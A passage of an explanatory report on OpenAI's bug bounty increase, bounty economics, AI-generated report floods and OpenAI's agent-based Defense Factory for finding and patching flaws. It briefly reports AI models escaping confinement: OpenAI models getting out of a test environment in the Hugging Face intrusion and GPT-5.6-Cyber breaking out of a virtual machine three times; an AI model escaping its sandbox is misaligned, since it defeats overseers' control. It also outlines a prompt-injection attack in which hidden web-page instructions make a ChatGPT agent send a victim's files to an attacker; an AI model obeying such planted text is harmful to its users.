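- **Leaks of OpenAI's confidential information.** For example, a model's answers might reveal proprietary details about how it reasons.
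- **Ways around account controls.** A banned user might find a way back in, or somebody might defeat the checks that are meant to stop automated use.

The last category is close to ordinary security. OpenAI treats ban evasion as a safety issue, but a trick belongs in the security program if it lets people reach features or data they have no permission to use, such as another customer's files. Both teams take part in triage and can transfer a report that a researcher sends to the wrong program.

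The public safety program does not cover jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safety rules. OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns for particular kinds of jailbreak, such as those that could get biological weapons information out of ChatGPT, and researchers have to apply to join. It may also reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and OpenAI can take a specific step to fix them.

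A researcher's reward can depend heavily on which program covers the report. Suppose the files in our example leak because of hidden instructions on a web page rather than a missing check. An attacker plants the instructions, and a victim's ChatGPT agent reads the page and sends the attacker the victim's files. OpenAI lists this kind of attack under the safety program. The victim loses the same files, but the researcher could expect at most $7,500, a quarter of the top base bounty for a critical security flaw. Unless OpenAI transfers such reports to the security program, researchers who work for the money have a good reason to look for missing checks instead.

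## What higher bounties can achieve when AI also finds bugs

OpenAI's higher rewards should bring in more reports of serious flaws. The size of the increase depends on how researchers respond to money, and the benefit depends on how many useless reports arrive with the good ones. Google offers the best evidence on both points. It tripled its top rewards in 2024, and its own researchers then measured the effect. In 2026, it closed part of a bounty program because it had so much trouble with useless reports.

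### When a search is worth the effort

Before testing a product, a researcher can estimate, at least roughly, whether the search will pay. It will if

*p* × (1 − *d*) × *R* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of finding a flaw that qualifies, *d* is the chance that somebody else has already reported it, *R* is the reward, and *c* is the cost of the researcher's time and tools.

In an invented example, a researcher expects to spend 40 hours searching a new ChatGPT feature for flaws and values their time at $100 an hour, so the search costs $4,000. They have a one in four chance of finding a qualifying flaw and a 20% chance that somebody else has already reported it. On average they will earn 0.25 × 0.8, or a fifth, of the reward, so the search is worthwhile only if the reward is above $20,000. They would go ahead for $30,000 but not for $6,500, OpenAI's limit for an ordinary finding in 2023.

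Some researchers could also sell to an exploit broker, a company that buys ways of breaking into software and resells them, often to governments. Brokers tend to offer far more than bug bounties do, but only for a narrow selection of flaws, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025). A broker would probably pay little for a missing check on OpenAI's own servers, because OpenAI can repair it in an afternoon, while a way into a popular phone may keep working for months on millions of devices. For most flaws in ChatGPT, the researcher's real alternative to OpenAI's bounty is to work on another company's.

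The company has its own calculation. A valid report is worth buying if

*H* > *R* + *t* ÷ *v*

where *H* is the harm the company expects to avoid by learning of the flaw, *t* is the cost of triaging one report, and *v* is the share of reports that are valid.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an unreported critical flaw has a 5% chance of causing a $2 million loss, for an expected harm of $100,000. The company pays $30,000 for a valid report and spends $300 of staff time checking each report it receives. If one report in ten is valid, the company spends $33,000 for each real flaw, well below the expected harm. If only one in 300 is valid, triage costs $90,000 and the total rises to $120,000, so the company loses money.

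Minor flaws stop being worth paying for much sooner. If the expected harm is $2,000 and the reward is $500, the company breaks even only when one report in five is valid. A flood of weak reports should push companies to pay less for minor findings, or stop accepting them, while still paying well for the most dangerous ones. Google did roughly this in 2026.

### What happened when Google tripled its top rewards

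In July 2024, Google raised the maximum reward in its main bounty program from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards for flaws in its least important products stayed the same. Wang and colleagues, who all have positions at Google, counted the distinct, valid flaws that researchers reported in the 18 months before the change and the six months that began with it. They compared the results with two other Google programs whose rewards had not changed. They stopped counting at the end of 2024 partly because AI tools for finding flaws spread quickly the next year.

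They measured the response as an elasticity, the percentage rise in flaws divided by the percentage rise in the average reward. An elasticity of 0.2 means that doubling rewards brings in 20% more flaws.

| Flaws reported | Per month, before and after | Average reward, before and after | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 → 48.3 | $1,507 → $4,175 | 0.21 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 → 15.3 | $2,292 → $7,558 | 0.24 |
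| Exceptionally good reports | 1.5 → 4.7 | $5,064 → $13,017 | 1.34 |

Researchers responded most strongly where Google had raised rewards most. They went from reporting roughly one flaw every three months in its most important domains to more than three a month, an elasticity of 7.24. The true figure could be from about 2 to 32, because there were so few of these flaws. These top-tier flaws are also the best evidence that the money caused the change, since the count jumped in the month when the rewards rose. For all flaws together, a jump in that month could not be distinguished from chance. Excluding flaws in Google's cloud products removed the overall rise but not the rise in valuable flaws.

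Higher pay hardly changed the number of newcomers each month, but a small group of them were unusually productive. Existing participants found many of the extra top-tier flaws, so they had apparently been able to find such flaws all along and had spent their time on something else. The share of medium-severity flaws fell, which fits that explanation.

Google's monthly payments for these flaws rose from about $53,000 to $202,000, based on the average rewards and monthly counts, and it received about 13 more flaws a month. Even if the higher rewards brought in all the additional flaws, each one cost Google nearly $11,500. Most of the money went to people who would have reported something anyway. The increase may still have been worthwhile, because many of the new flaws were more dangerous than the old ones.

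Earlier studies used data from bounty platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd to measure researchers' productivity. Wang and colleagues point out that such data made it hard to show cause and effect, and they believe theirs is the first study to estimate separate elasticities for flaws of different severity and impact. Surveys of bug hunters had already found that money was one of their main motives.

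Google's most striking results came from tripling its top reward, whereas OpenAI left its top base bounty at $100,000 and quadrupled the midpoints below it. If OpenAI's researchers responded as Google's did overall, a fourfold increase would bring in about 60% more flaws and multiply total payments by more than six. This is a rough guess, because an elasticity measured for one increase at one company may not hold for a larger increase at another.

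No major competing program is known to have raised its rewards during the 2024 study, so Google could also draw good researchers away from its rivals. OpenAI lacks that advantage now. On the day OpenAI announced its increase, Google introduced a $250,000 reward for taking full administrative control in its cloud (Arghire, 2026, *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward*).

### AI makes searching cheaper and duplicates likelier

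AI has reduced the work needed to find even very difficult flaws. In October, Google paid the security firm XBOW $250,000 for a complete attack on the Chrome browser, which XBOW's researchers had built in six days using an OpenAI model, according to *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit* (Cubbins, 2026). The article doesn't cover people who searched with the same model and found nothing, so we can't use it to estimate what a typical search now earns.

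Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to the company's strongest models to secure their software, has helped uncover more than 100,000 vulnerabilities, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). Anthropic (2026) wrote two days later that finding vulnerabilities was "easier than ever" but that the program had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

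When many people run similar models on the same software, they tend to find the same flaws. Zorz (2026) explains in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that this is why Anthropic is giving software makers less time to fix the flaws it reports to them. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the period from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest.

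For a bounty hunter, this cancels out much of the saving. Suppose AI reduces the 40-hour search in the earlier example to ten hours, plus $200 for the model, so that it costs $1,200. If the chance of a duplicate rises from 20% to 70% at the same time, the researcher can expect only 7.5% of the reward and still needs it to be above $16,000. The search has become 70% cheaper, but the reward that justifies it has fallen by only a fifth. (The numbers are invented, but a sharp rise in duplicates would have this effect with most others too.)

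AI has also made it very easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist. A maintainer may need an hour to discover that the supposedly faulty function was never in the program. This was already a serious problem in 2025, when AI "slop" sometimes overwhelmed reviewers, as Wang and colleagues note.

Some open-source projects have temporarily stopped accepting vulnerability reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, announced that they would accept no reports from July 1 to August 3, 2026, a break they called the "curl summer of bliss", according to Feedbagel's *curl project pauses vulnerability reporting for July 2026*. The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws in open-source software, also paused new reports because of an influx of AI-assisted research, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. These pauses give volunteers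 a rest, but anyone who finds a real flaw during one has nowhere to send it.

### How Google and GitHub changed their programs

Google began by asking for higher-quality proof in bug reports. In March 2026, the team running its open-source bounty said many AI-generated reports included hallucinations about how someone could trigger a flaw, or described flaws of little importance. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) quoted Google's request but presented it as a ban on AI-generated reports.

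That wasn't enough, and on October 1 Google stopped accepting reports about flaws in its open-source products, saying that the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid. The program is still open for supply-chain reports, which concern ways of tampering with software before it reaches users, although Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, described the whole program as suspended until 2027. Google will process the product reports it had already received. It plans to redesign the program and give an update in the first quarter of 2027.

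The program paid between $100 and $31,337. Anyone can ask a model to find flaws in Google's open-source code, so it makes sense that Google shut this program and kept the others open. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs*, pointed out that the timing was awkward, since Google had spent much of the year celebrating AI's skill at finding bugs.

Google had more trouble deciding what to pay for flaws in Chrome. In May, it cut the base reward to $500 for memory safety flaws, which let an attacker read or change parts of a computer's memory that should be off limits. SecurityWeek reported that some Chrome rewards fell to a tenth of their previous value. Google said that AI had made long write-ups effortless and that its own tools could now explain flaws and suggest fixes. It asked for short reports containing a reproducer (a file or small program that triggers the flaw) and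 whatever else its staff needed to confirm the flaw.

Five months later, Google reversed part of the cut. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* that the base reward had quadrupled to $2,000, with $4,000 for certain crashes and memory leaks in important parts of the browser. Kovacs (2026) was right to call the reversal partial in *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*, since a reward cut to a tenth and then quadrupled would still be at 40% of its old level. Even a partial reversal suggests that Google had cut too far.

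Over the same period, Google raised its top rewards for attacks on the security chip in its Pixel phones. An attack that takes over the chip without any action by the phone's owner and keeps control afterwards now earns up to $1.5 million instead of $1 million. Google said it was prioritizing kinds of Android flaws that AI tools have more trouble finding. It paid a record $17.1 million across its programs in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026, so it has moved money towards harder work without cutting its total spending.

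Since July 27, 2026, GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, has divided researchers between a public program with modest rewards and an invitation-only VIP program that pays at least three times as much.

| Severity | Public program | VIP program |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

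Researchers can qualify for GitHub's VIP program with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low ones. VIP researchers also get faster answers and closer contact with GitHub's engineers. In the public program, people without a good enough record on HackerOne, the platform GitHub uses, can send up to four reports while they build one.

This limit deals directly with weak reports, because someone sending hundreds of AI-written guesses soon uses up the four attempts, and a real discovery needs only one. It is a little hard on an honest beginner who misunderstands the rules four times. GitHub also replaced its reward ranges with fixed amounts, because ranges left researchers unsure what they would earn and made extra work for its staff.

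### How OpenAI's rewards compare

A company's highest advertised reward is a poor guide to what it pays for a particular flaw. The table below compares rewards, excluding bonuses, for a missing check that lets one customer read other customers' private data and a flaw that lets an attacker run their own code on the company's servers. The ordinary Google rates date from July 2024, so some may have changed.

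| Finding | OpenAI | Google | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading other customers' private data | Up to $30,000 if critical | Up to $13,337–$50,000, depending on the product and the data | $10,000 if critical; $30,000 or more for VIPs |
| Running code on the company's servers | Up to $100,000 if exceptional | Up to $75,000–$101,010; $250,000 for full control in the cloud | $10,000 if critical; $30,000 or more for VIPs |

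OpenAI's bounty for a missing check is now competitive. Its maximum is close to what Google pays when such a flaw exposes confidential information in Google's most important products, though Google pays up to $50,000 when the flaw exposes especially sensitive personal data. Before the increase, someone good at finding such flaws would have had a good financial reason to look for them at Google instead. OpenAI also pays a newcomer up to three times as much as GitHub does if both companies rate the flaw as critical.

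Google pays more than OpenAI for the rarest discoveries. To earn nearly $172,000 from OpenAI, a researcher needs an exceptional finding and all three bonuses, while Google offers $250,000 for the best cloud finding. Google's higher reward is reasonable because an attacker who took over its cloud could reach the systems of many other companies.

Anthropic is OpenAI's most obvious rival but a poor match for this table. The bounty it announced in 2025, which Wang and colleagues cite among that year's new AI programs, was for testing the safety defenses of its models, so it is closer to OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty than to rewards for flaws in servers and websites.

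### Whether OpenAI's bonuses will discourage weak reports

OpenAI's quality bonus encourages good researchers to write better reports, but it does little to stop bad reports. Only people who have found a real flaw can earn the extra 15% or so. People who submit many imaginary flaws earned nothing before the change and still earn nothing, so they have no new reason to stop.

Higher base rewards may even encourage them. Suppose an AI-written report costs $5 to produce and has a one in a thousand chance of being right. With an average reward of $2,500, each report earns $2.50 on average and isn't worth sending. If the reward quadruples to $10,000, each report earns $10, and sending thousands becomes a business. OpenAI would have to read about a thousand reports for every real flaw. (These numbers are invented too.)

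OpenAI has some protection that Google's open-source program lacked. For most of its products, outsiders have to test the live service, which takes more effort than asking a model to read a public repository. It also helps that OpenAI did not announce higher rewards for low-severity findings, and its agents may be able to test some claims before a person reads them.

Still, requiring a working demonstration would filter reports better than offering a bonus would. A machine can test the demonstration and reject the report if it fails. A successful demonstration also establishes much of what triage would otherwise have to check.

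Martin (2026), in *Google stopped paying for tails*, doubts that requiring proof will save bug bounties. He thinks reports have become a commodity and that the important work is now confirming and fixing flaws. He writes for Xint, a security firm that sells tools for finding flaws, so he has an interest in companies relying less on freelance researchers. But he is right that proof doesn't solve everything. Models can increasingly write working demonstrations, so a company could receive thousands of reports of real but minor flaws, many of them duplicates. That would be better than thousands of reports of imaginary flaws, but staff would still have to work through them.

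The case for the loyalty bonus is better. Experienced participants found many of the additional top-tier flaws in Google's program, and people with a record to protect have less reason to submit worthless reports. But the bonus at OpenAI's top tier is only about 15%, while the difference at GitHub is three- or fourfold. GitHub also admits a newcomer after one critical finding. Such newcomers were important at Google too, but OpenAI's loyalty bonus gives them little at first. The campaigns for new features may attract them instead.

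OpenAI could also copy Google's approach to Android and pay more for the kinds of flaws its models tend to miss. It sets the base bounty by severity, so it may pay $30,000 for a flaw its agents would have found the following week. Wang and colleagues could not say how many of the valuable flaws at Google the company's own testing would have found. As internal AI searches improve, OpenAI will need to answer the same question about its own flaws to know whether its bounties are worth the money.

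### The company as judge

In a bounty program, the company that pays the rewards has the final say in triage, and it saves money whenever it rejects or downgrades a report. Researchers see little of the evidence, and outsiders usually learn only about the reports that earned a reward. Abdullahi reported in *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* that OpenAI had rewarded 209 submissions in a little under two years. Outsiders would also need to know how many it rejected, and why, to tell whether it applied strict standards, turned down valid reports to save money, or mostly received worthless ones.

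Researchers find it especially hard to check whether a report is a duplicate. Under Google's published guide to report statuses, the company can close a report because its own staff had already found the flaw, and the researcher can't see the internal record to confirm this. If OpenAI's agents increasingly find flaws before outsiders do, honest researchers may be told more often that a flaw was already known, and some will stop believing it.

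Companies can reasonably answer that a high rejection rate is not evidence of unfairness, since most reports to Google don't lead to any fix. Publishing the details of rejected reports could also help attackers if a reviewer had rejected a valid one by mistake. Google gives a reason when it closes a report, and a researcher who disagrees can reply on the same report, though Google itself considers the objection. GitHub has promised to explain its reasoning about severity more clearly, and its fixed rewards leave less room for argument once the severity is settled.

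A company that cheats researchers will also lose them, and the best ones can easily go elsewhere. That risk protects well-known researchers more than beginners, who have little influence and may not know what a flaw is worth.

OpenAI could answer much of the criticism without revealing any flaws. It could publish how many reports it receives, how many it rejects as invalid, how many it closes as duplicates of earlier reports or of its own discoveries, and how often it changes a decision after an objection. For disputed duplicates, it could let Bugcrowd check the date on the internal record. Researchers would then have a better idea of *p* and *d* before spending a week looking for bugs.

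## How OpenAI uses AI to find and fix flaws in its own systems

OpenAI has said little about how the coming sprint will work. The best guides are its earlier sprint and the Defense Factory, the agent-run process that grew out of it. OpenAI has published encouraging percentages from this work, but not the total number of flaws it found or fixed.

### The earlier sprint

OpenAI declared an internal "code red" and worked on its defenses as urgently as it would respond to a real attack. More than 250 people from its security, research and product teams covered more than 100 service areas, which together included hundreds of systems. In OpenAI's *Defense Factory*, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the company's core products and platform, said the effort took precedence over everything except critical business operations.

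On the first day, OpenAI closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues. Staff were still mapping the company's systems and collecting known problems in one list, so many of the 53 were probably already known. The number is better evidence of how much engineers can fix when they put other work aside than of how well AI finds new flaws.

OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook*, a guide for other companies, proposes a similar six-week effort. An executive sponsors it and pauses less important projects. Engineers start on the most urgent problems in the first week, while colleagues map the systems and build copies of them for testing. Investigators turn what they learn into skills, which are reusable instructions for agents. OpenAI has put examples of its own skills on GitHub.

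The Defense Factory repeats the same five stages: inventory, discovery, dynamic validation, ownership assignment and verified remediation.

### Inventory

A company can't test a server it has forgotten about. Suppose the furniture shop from earlier has grown into a chain with dozens of websites and apps. It might still have a page online from a sale three years ago, written by someone who has since left.

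To find such things, agents compare the company's records of its cloud servers, its deployment settings (which control what runs where) and its records of which team looks after what. They link each address that outsiders can reach to the code behind it and the team responsible. This produces an inventory of the company's systems that notes where evidence is missing. If two teams could plausibly own the old sale page, a person decides which one does.

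At first, people at OpenAI had to find the right team for each system themselves. The company then put its information about services and owners into a form that agents could reuse. It still describes the skill for building and updating the inventory as "proposed", and whoever runs the process has to schedule the updates. If nobody does, new servers will soon be missing from the inventory.

### Discovery and triage

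In the second stage, agents get the inventory, the source code, the company's security policy and a threat model, which describes what attackers might want and how they might get in. They scan the code and look for attack paths, which are ways of combining weaknesses to reach something valuable. Their findings go into the shared pool of suspected flaws.

OpenAI's playbook includes one skill for scanning a whole code repository and another for scanning only the latest change. Scanning each change can catch a flaw before many attackers have time to look for it. For example, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers found five exploitable flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and that three were caught and fixed within days of entering the code.

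OpenAI had more trouble sorting the findings. Codex graded them against written severity criteria, but its early labels were too broad and changed with the wording of its instructions. OpenAI began tracking each version of the criteria and prompts. Reviewers recorded the priority they expected for a finding and why, so the company could test the agents against those expectations. People also spot-checked the results.

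Trail of Bits had much the same problem in its open-source work with OpenAI. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that models rate everything as critical unless given explicit guidance. An engineer who receives 80 "critical" issues still has to work out where to start.

Duplicate findings were such a problem that OpenAI stopped sending issues to its teams until it could detect duplicates better. It eventually identified 37% of findings as duplicates. Duplicates are unsurprising when several agents and older tools search the same code. At the furniture shop, one agent might report the missing check on the invoice page, another might find it through the mobile app, and a customer might already have complained about it. Trail of Bits considers duplicates the easiest part of triage to automate. Even simple AI tools can compare a new report with the open ones, especially if they look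 at which lines of code are affected.

### Dynamic validation in disposable copies

To confirm a flaw, agents need a copy of the application that they can run. They reread the code, reconsider whether an attacker could reach the flaw, and try to carry out the attack. OpenAI counts a flaw as validated only if an agent reproduces it. If a test disproves the flaw or is inconclusive, the agents record that with the finding. They also check again for duplicates, and a person must approve the result before it goes into the company's issue tracker.

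OpenAI isolates each copy from its live systems because an agent testing, for example, whether one customer can cancel another's sofa order should use invented customers and orders. It throws each copy away after one run.

Throwing the copy away keeps one test from affecting the next. Suppose an agent logs in as the shop's manager to look at a settings page and doesn't log out. A second agent then opens a stranger's invoice in the same copy and reports a serious flaw, though it has only shown that managers can read invoices. Starting every run from a fresh copy prevents this, and it also lets engineers test a fix under the same conditions in which the agent found the flaw.

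The copies also have to keep the agents confined, which is harder. The Hugging Face intrusion began when OpenAI's models got out of a test environment. Trail of Bits later asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, one of OpenAI's cybersecurity models, to escape from a virtual machine, a simulated computer often used to confine agents. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* says the model broke out three times, the last time by chaining three previously unknown flaws it had found on its own. The Defense Factory therefore also needs the other precautions in OpenAI's design, such as monitoring the agents and controlling their access to passwords and keys.

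At first, OpenAI had trouble getting copies to run. Some lacked software that the application needed, and others had different settings from the live system. A failed attack could mean that the flaw didn't exist or that the copy had no database. OpenAI started with a few services that it could run reliably and worked through the problems until it could tell these cases apart.

With those improvements, agents reproduced 19.5% of findings, and the false-positive rate after dynamic validation was 0.81%. A false positive is a reported flaw that is not real.

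### Finding the right team

Next, agents work out who should fix each validated flaw, using ownership records, the issue tracker and the company's internal chat. They write an issue that names an owner and includes the evidence. People handle the unclear cases.

OpenAI says teams accepted 90.6% of the assignments, so roughly one in eleven still needed sorting out. That seems good for a company with hundreds of systems, where a misdirected issue could sit for weeks with people who assume someone else is handling it. But the figure doesn't show how quickly teams accepted the issues or what share the early manual process assigned correctly. OpenAI also notes that assigning an issue doesn't mean the owner has acknowledged it.

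### From a merged patch to a working fix

In the last stage, agents use the issue, the evidence and any instructions stored with the code to write a patch to repair the flaw. They rerun the attack on a copy to see whether it fails, and check that everything else still works. A person reviews the patch, and an authorized person deploys it. Codex wrote all the patches in the earlier sprint.

OpenAI then found that some of its finished fixes weren't protecting anything yet. Programmers *merge* a patch when they add it to the main copy of the code, but the live system keeps running the old version until the company *deploys* the new one. If the furniture shop merges its fix on Monday but updates its website on Thursdays, strangers can read the invoices for three more days, while the issue tracker lists the problem as solved. If the update misses one of the shop's servers, the invoices stay exposed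 for longer.

Open-source projects have a version of this problem. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses "backport gaps", which are security fixes that a project has added to its main code but not to a released version. These gaps used to be very hard to find but are now very easy, which helps attackers too. The risk to OpenAI is lower where its code is private.

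After a small trial, OpenAI expanded its checks of deployed fixes, and it now comments on an issue when a check confirms the fix. It has not let the system reopen issues automatically. At the furniture shop, a check on Tuesday would reopen the invoice issue even though the patch is fine and only has to wait for Thursday.

This stage may also be less complete than the name "verified remediation" suggests. In its diagram, OpenAI calls the tests on live systems "proposed", although this may partly mean that each company has to build its own. OpenAI also cautions, in a note on its chart of urgent and high-priority fixes, that the deployed fix for an issue recorded as complete may not have been independently verified. The same caution seems sensible for the 53 issues closed on the first day.

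### What agents write down for next time

Agents keep what they learn about a system in a file called SECURITY.md, which they read and add to at every stage. The file can include a map of the system, the names of its owners, evidence from past investigations and checks that later agents should rerun.

The furniture shop's file might explain that customers may open only their own invoices, that the delivery calendar is public on purpose, and how to test the invoice page with two invented customers. The next agent could then concentrate on code that had changed instead of spending an hour investigating the calendar.

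Trail of Bits has found that written guidance of this kind makes a large difference. The security documentation of pyca/cryptography, a widely used Python encryption library, was "dramatically effective" at reducing false positives. Trail of Bits got its most consistent results when a file listed the documents for the models to consult.

Mistakes in a shared memory last. If an agent writes that only office staff can reach a page, and the shop later opens the page to customers, agents may keep skipping it. OpenAI has people review consequential changes, and a note to ignore something should probably count as one.

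### An example with 1,000 findings

Suppose agents and older tools produce 1,000 raw findings. With OpenAI's rate of duplicates, 370 of them repeat another finding, which leaves 630.

OpenAI doesn't say what the 19.5% is a share of. Agents reproduced about 123 findings if it is a share of the 630 distinct ones, or 195 if it is a share of all 1,000. The table continues the example for both cases, assuming the 0.81% is a share of reproduced findings and each of these gets an owner and a patch.

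| | 19.5% of distinct findings | 19.5% of all findings |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct findings | 630 | 630 |
| Reproduced | 123 | 195 |
| Reproduced but false | about 1 | about 2 |
| Assignments accepted | 111 | 177 |
| Patches rolled back | about 1 | about 1 |

The last row uses OpenAI's figure that it rolled back, or undid, 0.53% of its fixes. A third possibility is that the 19.5% covers only findings in services that agents could run properly. The example would then need another row for findings that nobody could test.

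Instead of 1,000 issues, an engineer receives perhaps 123, nearly all of them real and each with a demonstration attached.

Most of the distinct findings, between 435 and 507, end up unconfirmed. Many are presumably mistakes, but some could be real flaws that an agent failed to reproduce because a copy was incomplete or the attack was difficult. If one in 20 were real, that group would contain more than 20 real flaws, compared with one or two false alarms among the confirmed issues. The 0.81% figure is therefore a good reason to trust the flaws that agents confirm, but it isn't evidence that the rest are harmless.

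### What the percentages leave out

The percentages still imply minimum totals. OpenAI must have made at least 187 fixes to get a rollback rate of 0.53%, because one rollback in 186 fixes would round to 0.54%. Similarly, if OpenAI calculated its 0.81% false-positive rate as a share of reproduced findings, there must have been at least 123 of them. The true numbers could be many times higher.

OpenAI says little about the severity of the flaws, which can matter more than the number fixed: a hundred fixes to login systems would do more for security than a thousand to error messages. It reports that 53 issues were closed on the first day and includes a chart of selected findings marked as resolved over five weeks. Both the count and the chart combine urgent and high-priority issues, and neither shows how many flaws of each severity the agents found.

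OpenAI also doesn't estimate how many flaws its agents missed. It could make a rough estimate using its bug bounty. If outsiders reported 40 real flaws and the agents had independently found 30 of them, the agents would be missing about a quarter of the flaws that outsiders can find. That estimate would be too optimistic if the outsiders used the same models, because they and the agents would tend to miss the same flaws.

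OpenAI also hasn't published figures for its sprint's coverage, human effort or spending, though its playbook advises other companies to measure all three. It had more than 250 people on the sprint and didn't have to buy its models. A hospital with a four-person IT department can't tell from the results whether a Defense Factory would be worth the money. The playbook mentions that Ramp, a financial software company, fixed about 100 issues in six days with agents, and that people reviewed the changes. This example is a little more useful to a smaller company, but it also leaves out the cost.

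The low rollback rate doesn't mean the fixes are complete. Engineers usually undo a fix because it broke something. They have no reason to undo one that blocks one route to a flaw and leaves another open, since it doesn't break anything.

For *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password manager company 1Password had ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious, complicated flaws in real software. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw without wrongly changing how the software behaved. Both models had a low success rate across the test's scenarios. Some patches passed the tests but left the cause of the flaw in place, and others changed the software in subtle ways. The researchers concluded that highly automated repair was more likely to cause new problems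 or hide old ones than to fix the flaw.

That conclusion is probably too pessimistic for OpenAI's process. The researchers chose unusually difficult flaws and sometimes deliberately gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. OpenAI also runs its patches against working copies and has people review them. But its agents decide what to test, and if they miss a second route to the flaw when writing the patch, they may miss it again when checking. The share of fixes that withstand determined attempts to bypass them would be a much better measure than the share OpenAI rolls back.

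### Patch the Planet

OpenAI has said more about its work on other people's software. In June 2026, it started Patch the Planet with Trail of Bits to help the maintainers of important open-source projects find and fix flaws. A Trail of Bits engineer typically spends a week on a project, using OpenAI's models, and submits patches along with reports of the flaws.

In the first week, Trail of Bits worked on 19 projects and found hundreds of bugs. It publicly proposed 64 code changes and filed 51 public issues. By the time it published its account, maintainers had merged 37 of the changes and closed 19 of the issues with a fix. Some of the changes added tests or features that maintainers had wanted for a while, rather than repairing security flaws.

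The program has since grown a lot, and so has the number of unfixed flaws. Trail of Bits' running tally, which seems not to have changed since August, covers 72 codebases.

| Stage | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 2,055 | 100% |
| Still waiting for a patch | 1,376 | 67% |
| Patch written | 679 | 33% |
| Patch merged | 472 | 23% |

Even when experienced engineers bring OpenAI's models and offer to write the patches, about two thirds of the issues still have no patch. Maintainers have accepted most of the patches that exist. This suggests that, at least in this program, writing good patches takes more time than persuading maintainers to use them.

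Willing maintainers can fix flaws very quickly. Trail of Bits privately reported a group of flaws in aiohttp, which Python programmers use to build web services. The maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes themselves within hours.

OpenAI says that Trail of Bits engineers checked every security issue by hand before a maintainer saw it, because the models also produced many false positives. This is consistent with the 0.81% from OpenAI's own systems, which describes a different point in the process. Raw findings contain many mistakes, and either a careful engineer or a working test copy can remove most of them. In the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, GPT-5.5-Cyber identified hundreds of issues and automatically produced working demonstrations for 32.

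GitHub and Microsoft filtered even more heavily in a pilot called MDASH, reducing thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows the gap between finding and fixing flaws on a larger scale. Anthropic gives selected organizations access to its models and also scans open-source software itself. By May 2026, its scans had found 1,094 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity, and maintainers had patched 97, The Next Web reported. Anthropic acknowledged that fixing flaws was much harder than finding them.

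The gap between findings and fixes has since grown much wider. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record of its open-source work, 217 of them marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since September.

The fix rate of about 0.6% (217 of 37,966) counts flaws that maintainers hadn't heard about and so couldn't fix. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a further 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed. The rate is therefore about 4% of the flaws known to have reached maintainers, still far below the 23% in Patch the Planet, where engineers help to write the patches.

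The record probably also misses some fixes. VulnCheck found 442 entries in the CVE list that credit Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in Anthropic's record, and an entry often appears only once a fix is ready. Some of those entries may concern Anthropic's partners' software, which the record leaves out. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) checked VulnCheck's review against Anthropic's figures and found some of the criticism justified and some based on a misreading of the numbers. He noted that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and quietly patch flaws in their own products without appearing in the record.

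Those companies seem to be doing much better than the volunteers. Anthropic wrote in its May update that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks had more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. A single April release from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, included fixes for 271 flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model. According to *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026), that work took more than 100 developers roughly two months.

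The writer, who uses the name pancake, maintains radare2, a tool for analyzing programs, mostly alone and as a hobby. In October, pancake asked Anthropic to scan radare2's code, which has more than a million lines. Two weeks later, pancake received 372 well-written reports by email and spotted no false positives among them. The project's rules require it to fix and publish any known flaw within 24 hours.

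Other maintainers have received less accurate reports. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers decided that 19 of 34 published reports from the same scanning service did not describe vulnerabilities. Whether a bug counts as a vulnerability often depends on how people use the software, and a scanner may not have that information.

OpenAI is in a much better position than pancake to fix flaws. It employs the people who wrote its code, can tell them to stop other work, and decides when to deploy a fix. It should therefore be able to do as Mozilla did and fix a far larger share of its flaws than open-source volunteers can. But outsiders can't calculate that share without the total number of confirmed flaws, and OpenAI has published less about it than Anthropic and Trail of Bits have about their open-source work.

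### News of the next sprint

In September, OpenAI said a technical post about the Defense Factory was "coming soon". As of October 7, OpenAI's *Security* page did not list it, and the post does not seem to have appeared since. On November 2, OpenAI was still planning the next sprint. By early December, it had apparently announced neither a start date nor any results.

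## Who founded Cathedral and what the company does

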